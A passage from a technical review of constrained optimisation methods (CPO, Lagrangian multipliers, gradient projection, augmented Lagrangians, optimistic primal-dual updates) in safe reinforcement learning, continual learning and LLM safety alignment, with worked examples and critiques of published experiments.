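The methods reach that value differently. Dual ascent stores a multiplier and adjusts it a little at a time, whereas Achiam and colleagues write that CPO computes new ones "from scratch at each update". This removes the dual step size and the lag that causes overshoot. Lag matters most when a robot suddenly learns a new skill. In one of their tests, a four-legged robot called Ant earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than the circle. A learned multiplier kept the cost near its limit until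 about update 350, when Ant learned to run and the cost jumped. Dual ascent couldn't raise the multiplier fast enough to keep up. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit, but could greatly reduce its return. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all the tasks they tried.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues got the opposite result. Their original Safety Gym experiments compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The latter adds a learned multiplier to TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends. The experiments covered 18 environments, combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. All the constrained methods had a cost limit of 25, and each method had three runs per environment. Point and the wheeled robot Car trained for 10 million steps, and the four-legged Doggo for 100 million.

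The scores below are averages, scaled so that PPO without a limit scores 1 in every column. "Excess cost" is the amount by which cost exceeds 25 at the end of training, and "cost rate" covers all of training.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

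CPO removed only about two fifths of the excess, while the learned multipliers removed nearly all of it. The last column is more damaging to the case for CPO, which depends on what happens during training, because CPO's robots accumulated more than twice the cost of those trained with either learned-multiplier method. With Doggo, CPO's excess was slightly higher than that of PPO with no limit. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in the 2017 tests. Joshua Achiam was an author of both papers, so the criticism came partly from one of CPO's own developers.

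CPO should not have ended so far above a limit it was designed to enforce, but its supporters can partly defend the result. Ray and colleagues left out the extra safety margin, which had almost completely offset the approximation errors in 2017. They tuned the settings by hand and warned that the results may not show any method at its best. CPO also earned much more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, whose average return with Doggo was zero, and a robot that hardly moves can easily stay safe. The comparison dates from 2019 and is weak evidence about newer methods, but it shows that a correction computed at every step can still fail at almost every step if the predictions behind it are poor.

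### Small harms that add up

GEM checks only whether the next step will raise an old task's loss. The check ignores curvature, so a step that passes can still raise that loss slightly, and because each check starts from the current network, these increases can add up. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their networks for 5,500 steps on each Permuted MNIST task, so an increase of 0.0001 per step would add 0.55 to the old loss by the end of a single task. Shah and colleagues criticize both GEM and A-GEM for this, and their method, COLD, keeps a running total of forgetting instead.

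The check also fails when the network has learned an old task perfectly, because that task's gradient is then zero and the first update for the new task always passes. In the earlier pair of competing tasks, two weights should add up to 1 for the old task and 2 for the new one. If the network starts with the old task learned perfectly, the first update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the sum to 1.4 and the old task's loss to 0.16. The two tasks then pull in exactly opposite directions, so the correction cancels every further update. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum stops at 1.04 and the old loss at 0.0016. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on the learning rate, when a stated tolerance should determine it.

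CPO is less exposed to this problem because it compares the measured cost with a fixed limit in every round. If small errors push the cost above 25, CPO chooses the next update to bring it back down. GEM could do something similar by storing each old task's loss when training on that task ends and treating any later increase as an excess to remove. This would require storing only one extra number per task.

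Accumulated harm was modest in the original tests. On Permuted MNIST, Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting of 0.06 under both GEM and A-GEM, compared with 0.51 under plain training.

### Progress lost to the correction

Projection discards the part of an update that conflicts with old tasks, which also discards some learning. More learning should be lost as the number of tasks grows, because each one adds a constraint. Chaudhry and colleagues found that after enough tasks, GEM had to correct almost every update, while the share of updates that A-GEM corrected levelled off much lower. Shah and colleagues argue that projection can seriously limit learning when the tasks are very different.

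Correction had a small measured effect on early learning. Chaudhry and colleagues averaged the accuracy on a new task over its first ten batches of examples. On Split CIFAR, a sequence of image tasks, GEM scored 0.36 and A-GEM 0.35, compared with 0.30 for plain training. On Permuted MNIST, GEM scored 0.23 and A-GEM 0.29, compared with 0.26 for plain training. Correction had a clearer advantage after the last of 17 tasks. Each cell gives final accuracy, then forgetting, then training time in seconds.

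| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 47.9%, 0.51, 186 | 42.9%, 0.25, 105 |
| EWC | 68.3%, 0.29, 403 | 42.4%, 0.26, 250 |
| A-GEM | 89.1%, 0.06, 477 | 62.3%, 0.07, 449 |
| GEM | 89.5%, 0.06, 3,442 | 61.2%, 0.06, 5,238 |

Training on all the tasks mixed together reached 95.3% and 68.3%, so both methods still fell well short of the ideal. The comparison also disadvantaged EWC, which needs several passes through the data and a larger network to work well. More importantly, Chaudhry and colleagues did not test plain replay, which trains directly on stored examples. It is the obvious alternative, since GEM and A-GEM already store old examples and compute gradients on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato argue that plain replay would overfit the few examples in memory, but they don't test it either.

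GEM computes a gradient for every old task at every step, but this extra computation brought little benefit in these tests. Chaudhry and colleagues say A-GEM is about 100 times faster, although the training times above differ by factors of only 7 and 12. GEM's stricter constraints did protect the worst-affected Split CIFAR task on the stored examples, where accuracy fell by 0.05, compared with 0.15 under A-GEM. On new test images, however, accuracy fell by 0.14 under GEM and 0.15 under A-GEM, so the protection hardly extended beyond the stored examples.

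### Projected updates in language models

Newer work applies the same idea to language models with billions of weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as a new task and the model's general abilities as the old tasks. Its method, OGPSA, uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. Every few steps, it computes the gradient for each set. It removes any movement along those two directions from the safety updates.

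OGPSA is stricter than GEM because it also removes movement that would have *improved* the general abilities. If the old-task direction is (0, 1), GEM would leave a proposed update of (3, 1) unchanged, but OGPSA would reduce it to (3, 0). Because OGPSA holds the old losses level instead of only stopping them from rising, its multipliers can be negative.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on 10,000 safety examples, first to imitate refusals and then to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Higher scores are better throughout.

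| Test | Qwen: original, plain, projected | Llama: original, plain, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 44.8, 95.5, 97.1 | 56.6, 99.9, 94.5 |
| Refusing toxic requests | 16.0, 65.8, 63.6 | 15.8, 59.4, 45.8 |
| Following instructions | 64.3, 51.9, 64.0 | 67.3, 43.3, 57.7 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3, 0.5, 3.0 | 1.9, 0.3, 3.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5, 72.1, 70.6 | 71.1, 69.0, 70.0 |

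Projection's clearest benefit is in instruction following. Plain safety training lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 12 points, and projection recovered nearly all of them with only small changes in the two safety scores. For Llama, projection recovered about 14 of 24 lost points but made the model noticeably less likely to refuse toxic requests. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each ability matters.

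Sun and colleagues also report that the overall gain rises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. These figures average the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test with a tiny starting score can dominate the average. The factual questions account for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement for Qwen. For Llama they contribute 15.8 points, more than the total improvement of 13.2 points. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the results of the individual tests.

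Another of their experiments supports the worry about local approximations. When they trained Qwen on preferences alone and never recomputed the general-ability gradients, the score on factual questions was 1.50, about the same as without projection. Recomputing the gradients every 5 steps raised the score to 3.35. The directions worth protecting evidently change as the model trains, so old gradients give little protection.

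Projection added a moderate amount of training time. For the imitation stage on Qwen, plain training took 1 hour 49 minutes, training with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and training with 10,000 general examples mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes. Mixing also diluted the safety training. After both stages, Qwen scored 73.2 on jailbreak resistance with mixing and 97.1 with projection. But the mixture used a fixed proportion of general data, and Sun and colleagues did not test a learned multiplier on the same 400 reference examples.

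### What would justify the cost

A fair test for robots would compare CPO with a learned multiplier that has a stricter limit, such as 15 instead of 25. This margin takes little computation and keeps overshoot below the real limit, but it reduces reward somewhat. CPO would be worth its extra computation if it reached the same return with fewer unsafe steps over all of training, especially in tasks where the robot suddenly learns a new skill. Testing CPO with exact gradients in a small simulated world, and also with estimated gradients, would show whether its failures come from the linear model or from noisy measurements.

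For networks that learn a sequence of tasks, correcting every update should be compared with replay that uses a learned weight for each old task, with the same stored examples and training time. The sequence should be long enough for small harms to build up, and accuracy on the old tasks should be measured throughout training. If the network trained with replay forgets more during training but reaches the same final accuracy, correcting every update is worthwhile only for networks that are used while still learning.

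## Does a multiplier find the solution of the constrained problem?

The case for learned multipliers depends on the assumption that once dual ascent has found the right multiplier, training with it produces the right model. This was true of the bowl-shaped problem in the first section. On harder problems, a duality gap may keep multipliers from reaching the best feasible value. Even when the gap is zero, many models can tie for the best value of the weighted objective at the right multiplier, and some of them break the limit.

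### A problem that curves the wrong way

Ramirez and colleagues show the gap by minimising cos x over a single variable x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x that satisfies the constraint. For ε = 0.5, this is x ≈ 0.524, where the objective is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

A fixed weight c turns the objective into cos x + c sin x. This function is arch-shaped, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1, including the correct multiplier of 0.577, therefore gives x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which uses none of the amount the constraint allows.

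Ramirez and colleagues use the example to argue against fixed penalties, but a plain multiplier fails on it too. With λ = 0.577, the Lagrangian is flat at the solution, x = 0.524, but its second derivative there is −cos x − λ sin x ≈ −1.15, so the solution is a local maximum. Exact dual ascent jumps between the two ends of the interval. The dual function is the smaller of 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ, which peaks at 0.5 when λ = 1, so the duality gap is 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.366. Small gradient steps don't help either. The curvature damped the swings of x in the bowl-shaped problem, but here it is negative and amplifies them until x hits the ends of the interval.

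An augmented Lagrangian can fix this. Near the limit it adds (β/2)(sin x − 0.5)² to the Lagrangian, which raises the second derivative at the solution by β cos² x = 0.75β. Once β is above about 1.54, the solution changes from a local maximum to a local minimum. It becomes the lowest point on the whole interval only when β passes about 4.62. With β = 2, for example, the augmented Lagrangian is 0.54 at x = π/2, well below its value of 0.866 at the solution.

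Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right x for eight limits between 0.1 and 0.8. They used a multiplier with a proportional term, as in PID control, instead of the quadratic term. The two are equivalent here because the quadratic term changes the slope by the same amount as adding β times the excess to λ. For a well-behaved local solution of any such problem, a large enough β makes the Lagrangian curve upwards. But nobody knows in advance how large β must be, and a very large β makes the training problem badly conditioned.

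Jumping between the ends can also be useful. A model that spent half its time at x = 0 and half at x = π/2 would have an average sin x of 0.5, exactly at the limit, and an average cos x of 0.5, lower than the 0.866 achieved by the best single x. The gap exists because the model must commit to one x, and it would vanish if the model could choose between the two ends at random with equal probability.

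### Why constrained decision processes have no gap

A policy in reinforcement learning can toss coins, since it assigns a probability to each action. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that a CMDP has no duality gap under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must satisfy every constraint with room to spare, a requirement called Slater's condition. The proof goes roughly as follows:

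1. For each state and action, let ρ(s, a) be the share of discounted time in which the policy is in state s and takes action a. The return is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ.
2. Mix the shares of any two policies in any proportion. Some policy produces exactly the mixed shares. In state s it picks action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.
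3. Suppose one policy earns a return of 10 at a cost of 20 and another earns 20 at a cost of 40. Then some policy earns 15 at a cost of 30. The curve of best return against the cost limit therefore has no dents.
4. At any limit with room to spare, a straight line can touch such a curve from above. The slope of the line is the multiplier, and its height at the limit is the best bound that multipliers give. It equals the best return.

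Step 2 usually produces a randomised policy, so the result would fail if policies had to be deterministic.

A neural network can't represent every policy. Let ν be the largest total difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of a desired policy and those of the closest policy the network can represent. Paternain and colleagues prove that the best bound available through multipliers is then within

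(B_r + λB_c) × ν/(1 − γ)

of the true optimum. B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ is the multiplier (the sum of multipliers if there are several) for a slightly tighter limit. With B_r = B_c = λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 200ν. If ν is 0.01, the error is at most 2, on a return that can't exceed 100.

However, ν may be large. Paternain and colleagues point out that policy networks often output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent a policy that steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half. If the curve is centred between the two directions, the robot mostly drives straight into the obstacle.

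They tested this in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each value of the multiplier λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. With one policy-gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Coarser policies, which had to treat all the squares in a group alike, left larger gaps, and the coarsest could not learn the task.

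Later work sometimes applies the theorem to very large state spaces. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to justify a primal-dual method for language models, but only for policies with a separate parameter for every state and action. No real language model has these separate parameters, since a state includes the prompt and the conversation so far. The result can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where they are known only to lie within a range. The duality gap is positive, and it returns to zero when the range shrinks to a point. A robot trained in a simulator that only roughly matches its workplace is closer to the uncertain case.

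### Two actions and a tie

A zero duality gap guarantees that the dual problem has the right optimal *value*, but the multiplier may not identify the right policy. For example, in a problem with one state and two actions, action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the average cost may not exceed 0.4. The best policy plays A 40% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.4.

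If p is the probability of A, the return minus λ times the excess cost is p − λ(p − 0.4). The best p is 1 when λ is below 1 and 0 when λ is above 1. When λ = 1, the expression equals 0.4 for every p. So the multiplier gives the constrained problem's optimal return, 0.4, but doesn't determine how often to play A.

Dual ascent with a step size of 0.5, starting at λ = 0.95, settles into a cycle:

| Round | λ | Winning action | Cost | Change in λ |
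|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 1 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 1.25 | B | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.05 | B | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.85 | A | 1 | +0.30 |
| 5 | 1.15 | B | 0 | −0.20 |

After round 5, λ is back at 0.95. The average cost over the cycle is 0.4, as required, but no single round has a cost of 0.4. Stopping training after round 4 gives a policy with two and a half times the permitted cost, and stopping after round 5 gives one that earns no reward. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1, but the policy still jumps between the same two extremes.

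In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a general reason to expect ties like this one. For any fixed λ, the altered reward defines an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. The solution of a CMDP is often randomised, and in that case the right λ must leave it tied with a deterministic policy. The same four authors proved zero duality gap in 2019, but these ties make that proof much less useful to someone who wants a finished policy.

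The textbook solution is to save every policy produced during training and pick one at random for each use. In the example, two fifths of the saved policies would play A every time. The average would meet the limit, but any particular user might get a policy that breaks it. If each policy is a table of action probabilities, one can instead average the tables into a single policy that plays A 40% of the time. Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't produce this average policy, and storing thousands of large networks is impractical.

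### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a policy that varies with the multiplier instead of a single fixed one. They give the policy the current λ as an input, alongside what the agent senses, and train it to do well for every λ in some range. After training, the agent keeps measuring its costs and updating λ as it acts, so λ records how far over or under its allowance the agent has been. In the two-action problem, it would keep playing A, B, B, A, B, and its long-run cost would stay at 0.4.

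The main example is a patrol. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Tossing a fair coin at every step gives a third of the time in each place, which is optimal. No choice of weights on the regions makes this the only optimal policy. If both weights are below the base's reward of 1, the agent shuttles in and out of the base and spends half its time there. If one region's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent never leaves that region. If both weights are 1, all policies tie.

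Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent whose multipliers keep being updated as it runs meets every limit in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far any one step's reward can be from its target. The proof needs Slater's condition, unbiased measurements and a policy that is the best response to each λ. In a version with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 test runs met the requirements over 200,000 steps.

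Limiting a long-run average may be fine for motor wear, where a careful hour can make up for a careless one, but it clearly isn't for collisions with people. The agent also needs to measure the constrained quantity after deployment, which a robot may be able to do for torque but a language model can rarely do for harm.

Other researchers add the running total to the state to enforce stricter limits. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues tracks the remaining allowance and sets the reward to minus infinity once it runs out. The aim is to meet the limit in practically every episode. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to bound both the lost reward and the violations.

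### Classifiers can split instead of tossing coins

A classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so the argument from randomised policies doesn't apply directly. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that splitting the inputs can replace randomisation. If no single input has a positive probability, as with photographs or scans, a flexible enough classifier can treat 40% of the inputs one way and the rest another. Over the whole population, this has the same effect as choosing between the two treatments with a biased coin. For problems with a finite set of classes, the splitting closes the duality gap for an ideal model even if the losses are not convex in the model's outputs. It isn't necessary when the losses are convex.

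For a real network and a finite sample, their bounds are

|best feasible loss − dual value| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

constrained loss ≤ limit + ζ

M, ν (the network's shortfall in flexibility) and ζ (the sampling error) are the same as in the theorem on task multipliers, and Δ measures the total size of the multipliers. With M = 1, ν = 0.01, ζ = 0.02 and Δ = 4, the dual value is within 0.15 of the best feasible loss, and the excess over the limit is at most 0.02. Tight limits make Δ large, which weakens the bound on the dual value but not the bound on the excess. Halving ζ takes about four times as many examples, and in continual learning those have to fit in the replay buffer.

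The second bound holds for *some* model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers, but other minimisers may not meet the limits. The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose between them during training, which is another form of the problem in the two-action tie.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, ask when every such model is close to feasible. Their crucial assumption is that the main loss is *strongly convex* in the model's outputs, meaning it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. With an ideal, fully flexible model, the Lagrangian then has only one minimiser for each set of multipliers. The reward in the two-action problem is linear in p, so it violates this assumption. Squared error satisfies it, but cross-entropy may not, because it flattens out as a network becomes confident.

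They also assume smooth losses, an ideal model that satisfies the constraints by a margin, and constraints whose gradients point in genuinely different directions at the solution. Their bound on how far the constraint values can be from the ideal model's grows with the square root of ν. With every constant in the bound set to 1, including the multiplier, ν = 0.01 allows an error of 0.6, and reducing the error to 0.06 takes a ν of 0.0001. The theorem gives good reason to expect larger networks to do better, but the bound is too loose to certify a model.

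The experiment used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, to train a small network to predict reoffending. The constraints limited how much its predictions could change if only the person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy settled, at least one constraint exceeded its limit in 85% of the iterations, but the violations were small. The last model had about the same accuracy and constraint values as a model chosen at random from the saved ones. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. A designer who can tolerate small violations, or who sets the limit slightly tighter to allow for them, could reasonably deploy the last model.

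Elenter and colleagues also bound the violation at the best multipliers reached during training, those with the highest dual value. The bound may not hold for the last multipliers, and finding the best ones would require computing the dual function accurately at many points.

### Augmented Lagrangians for the final policy

A *last-iterate* guarantee covers the final policy from training, which is the one people deploy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* by adding a quadratic term to the objective.

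In the two-action problem, the quadratic term subtracts (β/2)(p − 0.4)² near the solution. At λ = 1 the tie disappears and p = 0.4 is the only best choice. Where the term applies, the best p at other multipliers is 0.4 + (1 − λ)/β, so a small error in λ now causes only a small error in the policy. Suppose β = 5 and λ starts at 0. The first policy plays A 60% of the time. Lu and colleagues' update adds half of β times the excess to λ, raising λ to 0.5. The next three policies play A 50%, 45% and 42.5% of the time. Every policy in the sequence exceeds the 40% limit, but the sequence converges to it.

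Their general method solves the augmented problem more accurately in each round and then updates the multipliers. To bring both the lost return and the violation within a distance a of zero, it needs on the order of 1/a² rounds and 1/a⁶ gradient evaluations, so halving the error takes 64 times as much computation. Earlier methods for small problems have much better rates, some proportional to log(1/a), but they are hard to combine with large networks. PPO or a similar algorithm can solve the augmented problem with few changes.

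The guarantee depends on conditions that a robot like Point doesn't meet:

- Every state must have at least some minimum probability of being the starting state. The bound on the inner solver's error grows with the inverse square of this minimum. With 1,000 equally likely states the factor is a million, and with continuous sensor readings there is no positive minimum at all.
- The analysis uses exact gradients, while a robot estimates them from a few episodes.
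- The proofs cover tables of action probabilities and *log-linear* policies, which compute each action's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. They don't cover neural networks.

The log-linear result also assumes that the cross-entropy between the intended policy and the closest available one is almost zero. But cross-entropy can't fall below the intended policy's entropy, which is about 0.67 nats for a policy that plays A 40% of the time. The assumption makes sense only if it refers to the KL divergence.

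In a small grid world, the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating while the augmented method converged smoothly. On the larger robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Lu and colleagues report that the augmented method performed comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. PPO-Lagrangian has no last-iterate guarantee, so the augmented method's guarantee brought no obvious practical gain on these tasks.

### Optimistic updates for language models

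Even a simple model can oscillate. The Lagrangian of the two-action problem equals 0.4 − (p − 0.4)(λ − 1). If p and λ both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their combined distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step until p reaches 0 or 1. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the general version of this calculation.

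Their remedy is an *optimistic* update, which predicts the other player's next move and responds to that prediction. A simple form replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the example above, with the same step size, this shrinks the distance by about 0.5% per step.

Li and colleagues apply this to a language model that maximises helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping its average safety score above a threshold. The KL penalty removes ties by giving each λ a single best distribution over answers, but a light penalty only turns the jump into a steep slope. In an example with two possible answers, one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the rewarded answer may appear at most 30% of the time. If its reference probability is 30% and the KL weight is 0.05, the best model gives it 76% of the time at λ = 0.9, 30% at λ = 1 and 5% at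 λ = 1.1.

They prove that optimistic updates converge at a *linear* rate, meaning that a bound on a combined measure of the policy's and the multipliers' errors shrinks by a constant factor ρ each round. With ρ = 0.99, the bound falls to 1% of its starting value after about 460 rounds. This result applies to updates that can set the probability of every possible answer directly. For a model with adjustable weights, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each round, multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 200 when ρ = 0.99.

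It also depends on the smallest probability that the model gives to any possible answer. The assumption that this probability is above zero is true for a language model, but nearly useless because the probability is so small. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, so the smallest probability can't be above about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

Li and colleagues also use the two-answer problem above as their test case. With step sizes of 0.6 for both methods, optimistic updates converged and ordinary ones didn't. A calculation near the solution suggests that ordinary simultaneous updates would converge if the multiplier's step were below about 0.24, because the KL penalty adds some damping. The example therefore supports the claim that optimistic updates tolerate larger steps more than the claim that ordinary updates can't work.

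The same applies to their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 27,000 training prompts. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method ended up less safe. Comparing each method at its own best step size would be more informative.

The experiments also use a simpler algorithm than the analysis. They train the policy with PPO and apply the optimistic formula only to the logarithm of the multiplier. The formula is twice the current excess minus the previous one. Its sum over a run is the running total of the excess plus the latest excess, which is proportional-integral control. Work on control engineering, augmented Lagrangians and optimistic updates has therefore arrived at much the same correction, and this agreement matters more than any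 of the individual rates.

### What would settle the matter

No proof yet covers a neural-network policy trained as in PPO-Lagrangian, with costs estimated from a limited number of episodes and one policy update per multiplier update. Such a proof would have to bound how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, and the bound would have to be smaller than the limit itself. A counterexample would be just as useful if it showed that training with a standard network and a proportional term never converges, however small the steps are.

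An experiment could answer the practical question sooner. Researchers could start with CMDPs small enough for linear programming to solve exactly, including some whose best policy has to randomise. They would train plain, proportional, augmented and optimistic multipliers on them with equal tuning budgets, using both flexible policies and the usual Gaussian ones. They would then freeze the last policy from each run and compare its cost on fresh episodes with that of a policy chosen at random from those saved during the run.

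Measuring whether a policy meets its cost limit takes far more episodes than training normally provides. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 25, the average over the 20 episodes in one epoch has a 95% confidence interval of about ±11. With a limit of 25, that is too imprecise to distinguish a safe policy from one that is 40% over. Narrowing the interval to ±1 takes about 2,400 episodes per policy, which is practical in a simulator.

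## Do learned multipliers beat fixed penalties in experiments?

Theory doesn't settle whether a learned multiplier works better than a well-chosen fixed weight, so answering the question takes experiments that train both on the same tasks. In the largest such experiment, on simulated robots, the ordinary multiplier came closer to the limit than the fixed weights but didn't clearly earn more reward. In continual learning, a recent test found a much bigger advantage for multipliers, but its fixed penalties were probably too weak for a fair comparison.

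### Twenty-five weights on eight robot tasks

Spoor and colleagues used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In four of them, the Point robot drives in a circle, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding certain areas and objects. In the other four, simulated walking robots called Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward as fast as they can under a speed limit.

For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 20% larger than the last. They repeated every training with ten random seeds to show how much the results depended on luck. They plotted average cost and return and smoothed the results into curves. They then set two cost limits per task, using 10 and 25 for Point and 25 and 400 for the walking robots, and read from the curves the weight that should meet each limit. For each limit, they trained ten new robots with that weight,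 ten with an ordinary learned multiplier, and ten with PID control. The experiment took 2,480 runs, including 2,000 for the sweep of fixed weights.

The return-cost curve for the circle task rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off, while the curve for the button task has much the same slope everywhere. Since the right multiplier is the slope of the curve at the limit, the shape affects how hard it is to choose a fixed weight. Many weights lead to nearly the same cost at a sharp bend, but one weight suits every point on a straight stretch equally well, so a slightly different weight can shift the robot's cost from one end of the stretch to the other. This may be why the weight selected for the button task gave a cost of 14 when the limit was 25, although Spoor and colleagues attribute the gap to the smoothing.

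The curves show the trade-offs PPO found, which may be worse than the best possible ones. Hopper's curve flattens and then steepens again, which the optimal curve can't do if policies can be random.

### Hitting the limit and earning reward

No method was best in all 16 combinations of task and limit. The table shows counts over these combinations, based on the average cost and return over the last 5% of training.

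| Method | Average cost over the limit | Best return within the limit | Average cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fixed weight | 7 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 2% to 127% |
| Ordinary multiplier | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 78% to 111% |
| PID control | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 41% to 275% |

In the remaining case, the goal task with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. The ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit in four cases, by only 1% to 11%, and never fell more than about a fifth below it. The fixed weights stayed below half the limit in six cases.

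The multiplier's advantage mostly disappears when we compare reward alone. In seven of the 16 cases, both the fixed weight and the ordinary multiplier stayed within the limit on average. The fixed weight earned more reward in four of these cases and the multiplier in three. So the multiplier helps find the limit, but the resulting policies are no better than those from a suitable fixed weight.

The comparison is also a little unfair to fixed weights. A designer who had already run the sweep would look at the actual runs instead of a smoothed curve, try a few neighbouring weights and keep the best one that met the limit. But few designers can do 250 runs per task to find a weight. The sweep does have the advantage of covering every limit at once, whereas the multiplier has to be trained again for each new limit.

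### Variation between runs

Averages over ten seeds hide a lot here. Each cell below gives the return, then the cost, with standard deviations.

| Task and limit | Fixed weight | Ordinary multiplier | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, 10 | 5.8 ± 2.8, 8.5 ± 4.8 | 6.6 ± 3.1, 9.1 ± 2.5 | 22.3 ± 1.6, 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Point goal, 25 | 23.8 ± 0.9, 25.5 ± 1.8 | 22.8 ± 1.9, 25.5 ± 0.6 | 24.7 ± 0.7, 30.8 ± 2.0 |
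| Ant, 25 | −2,602 ± 6,697, 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387 ± 23, 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332 ± 73, 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 ± 1,972, 284 ± 428 | 2,940 ± 534, 315 ± 191 | 3,366 ± 818, 387 ± 62 |

The fixed weight counts as the best method for HalfCheetah because its average cost of 284 is below the limit of 400. At least one of the ten robots must still have broken the limit, because ten costs between 0 and 400 couldn't have a spread of 428. Ant's average return of −2,602 probably reflects a few runs that failed badly, since the spread is more than twice the size of the average.

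A company that trains and deploys one robot gets a single draw from this distribution. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Their published curves are averages, so readers can't count how many robots met each limit.

### One PID setting

PID control did worst on the goal task with a limit of 10, where its average cost was nearly three times the limit. Raising the limit to 25 increased its average cost by only about 3 units.

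The likely reason is the tiny gains of 0.0001, the only setting that Spoor and colleagues tested. If a robot is 15 over its limit, the integral term adds 0.0015 to the multiplier per epoch, while the ordinary update adds 0.525. At that rate, the PID controller would add about 2.6 over all 1,750 epochs of training, an amount the ordinary update adds in five epochs. The penalty was probably still too small when training ended. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing more settings would be informative.

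### A multiplier for every weight of a robot model

The corresponding test in continual learning comes from *SAMBAR*, a 2026 paper on robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *SAMBAR* starts from an existing model, π0.5, and teaches it new tasks one at a time from demonstrations. The method, also called SAMBAR, uses no demonstrations of the old tasks, only the old weights and a record of how important each one was.

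SAMBAR constrains the network's weights instead of its loss on old tasks. For each new task, training goes as follows:

1. Save the current weights θ* and set a multiplier u to zero for every weight.
2. Estimate each weight's importance to the new task, F_new, by averaging squared gradients, much as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does. A running average from earlier tasks supplies F_old.
3. Give each weight an *anchor*, z = (F_old θ* + F_new θ) / (F_old + F_new).
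4. Take a gradient step to lower the imitation loss plus u(θ − z) + (ρ/2)(θ − z)² for every weight.
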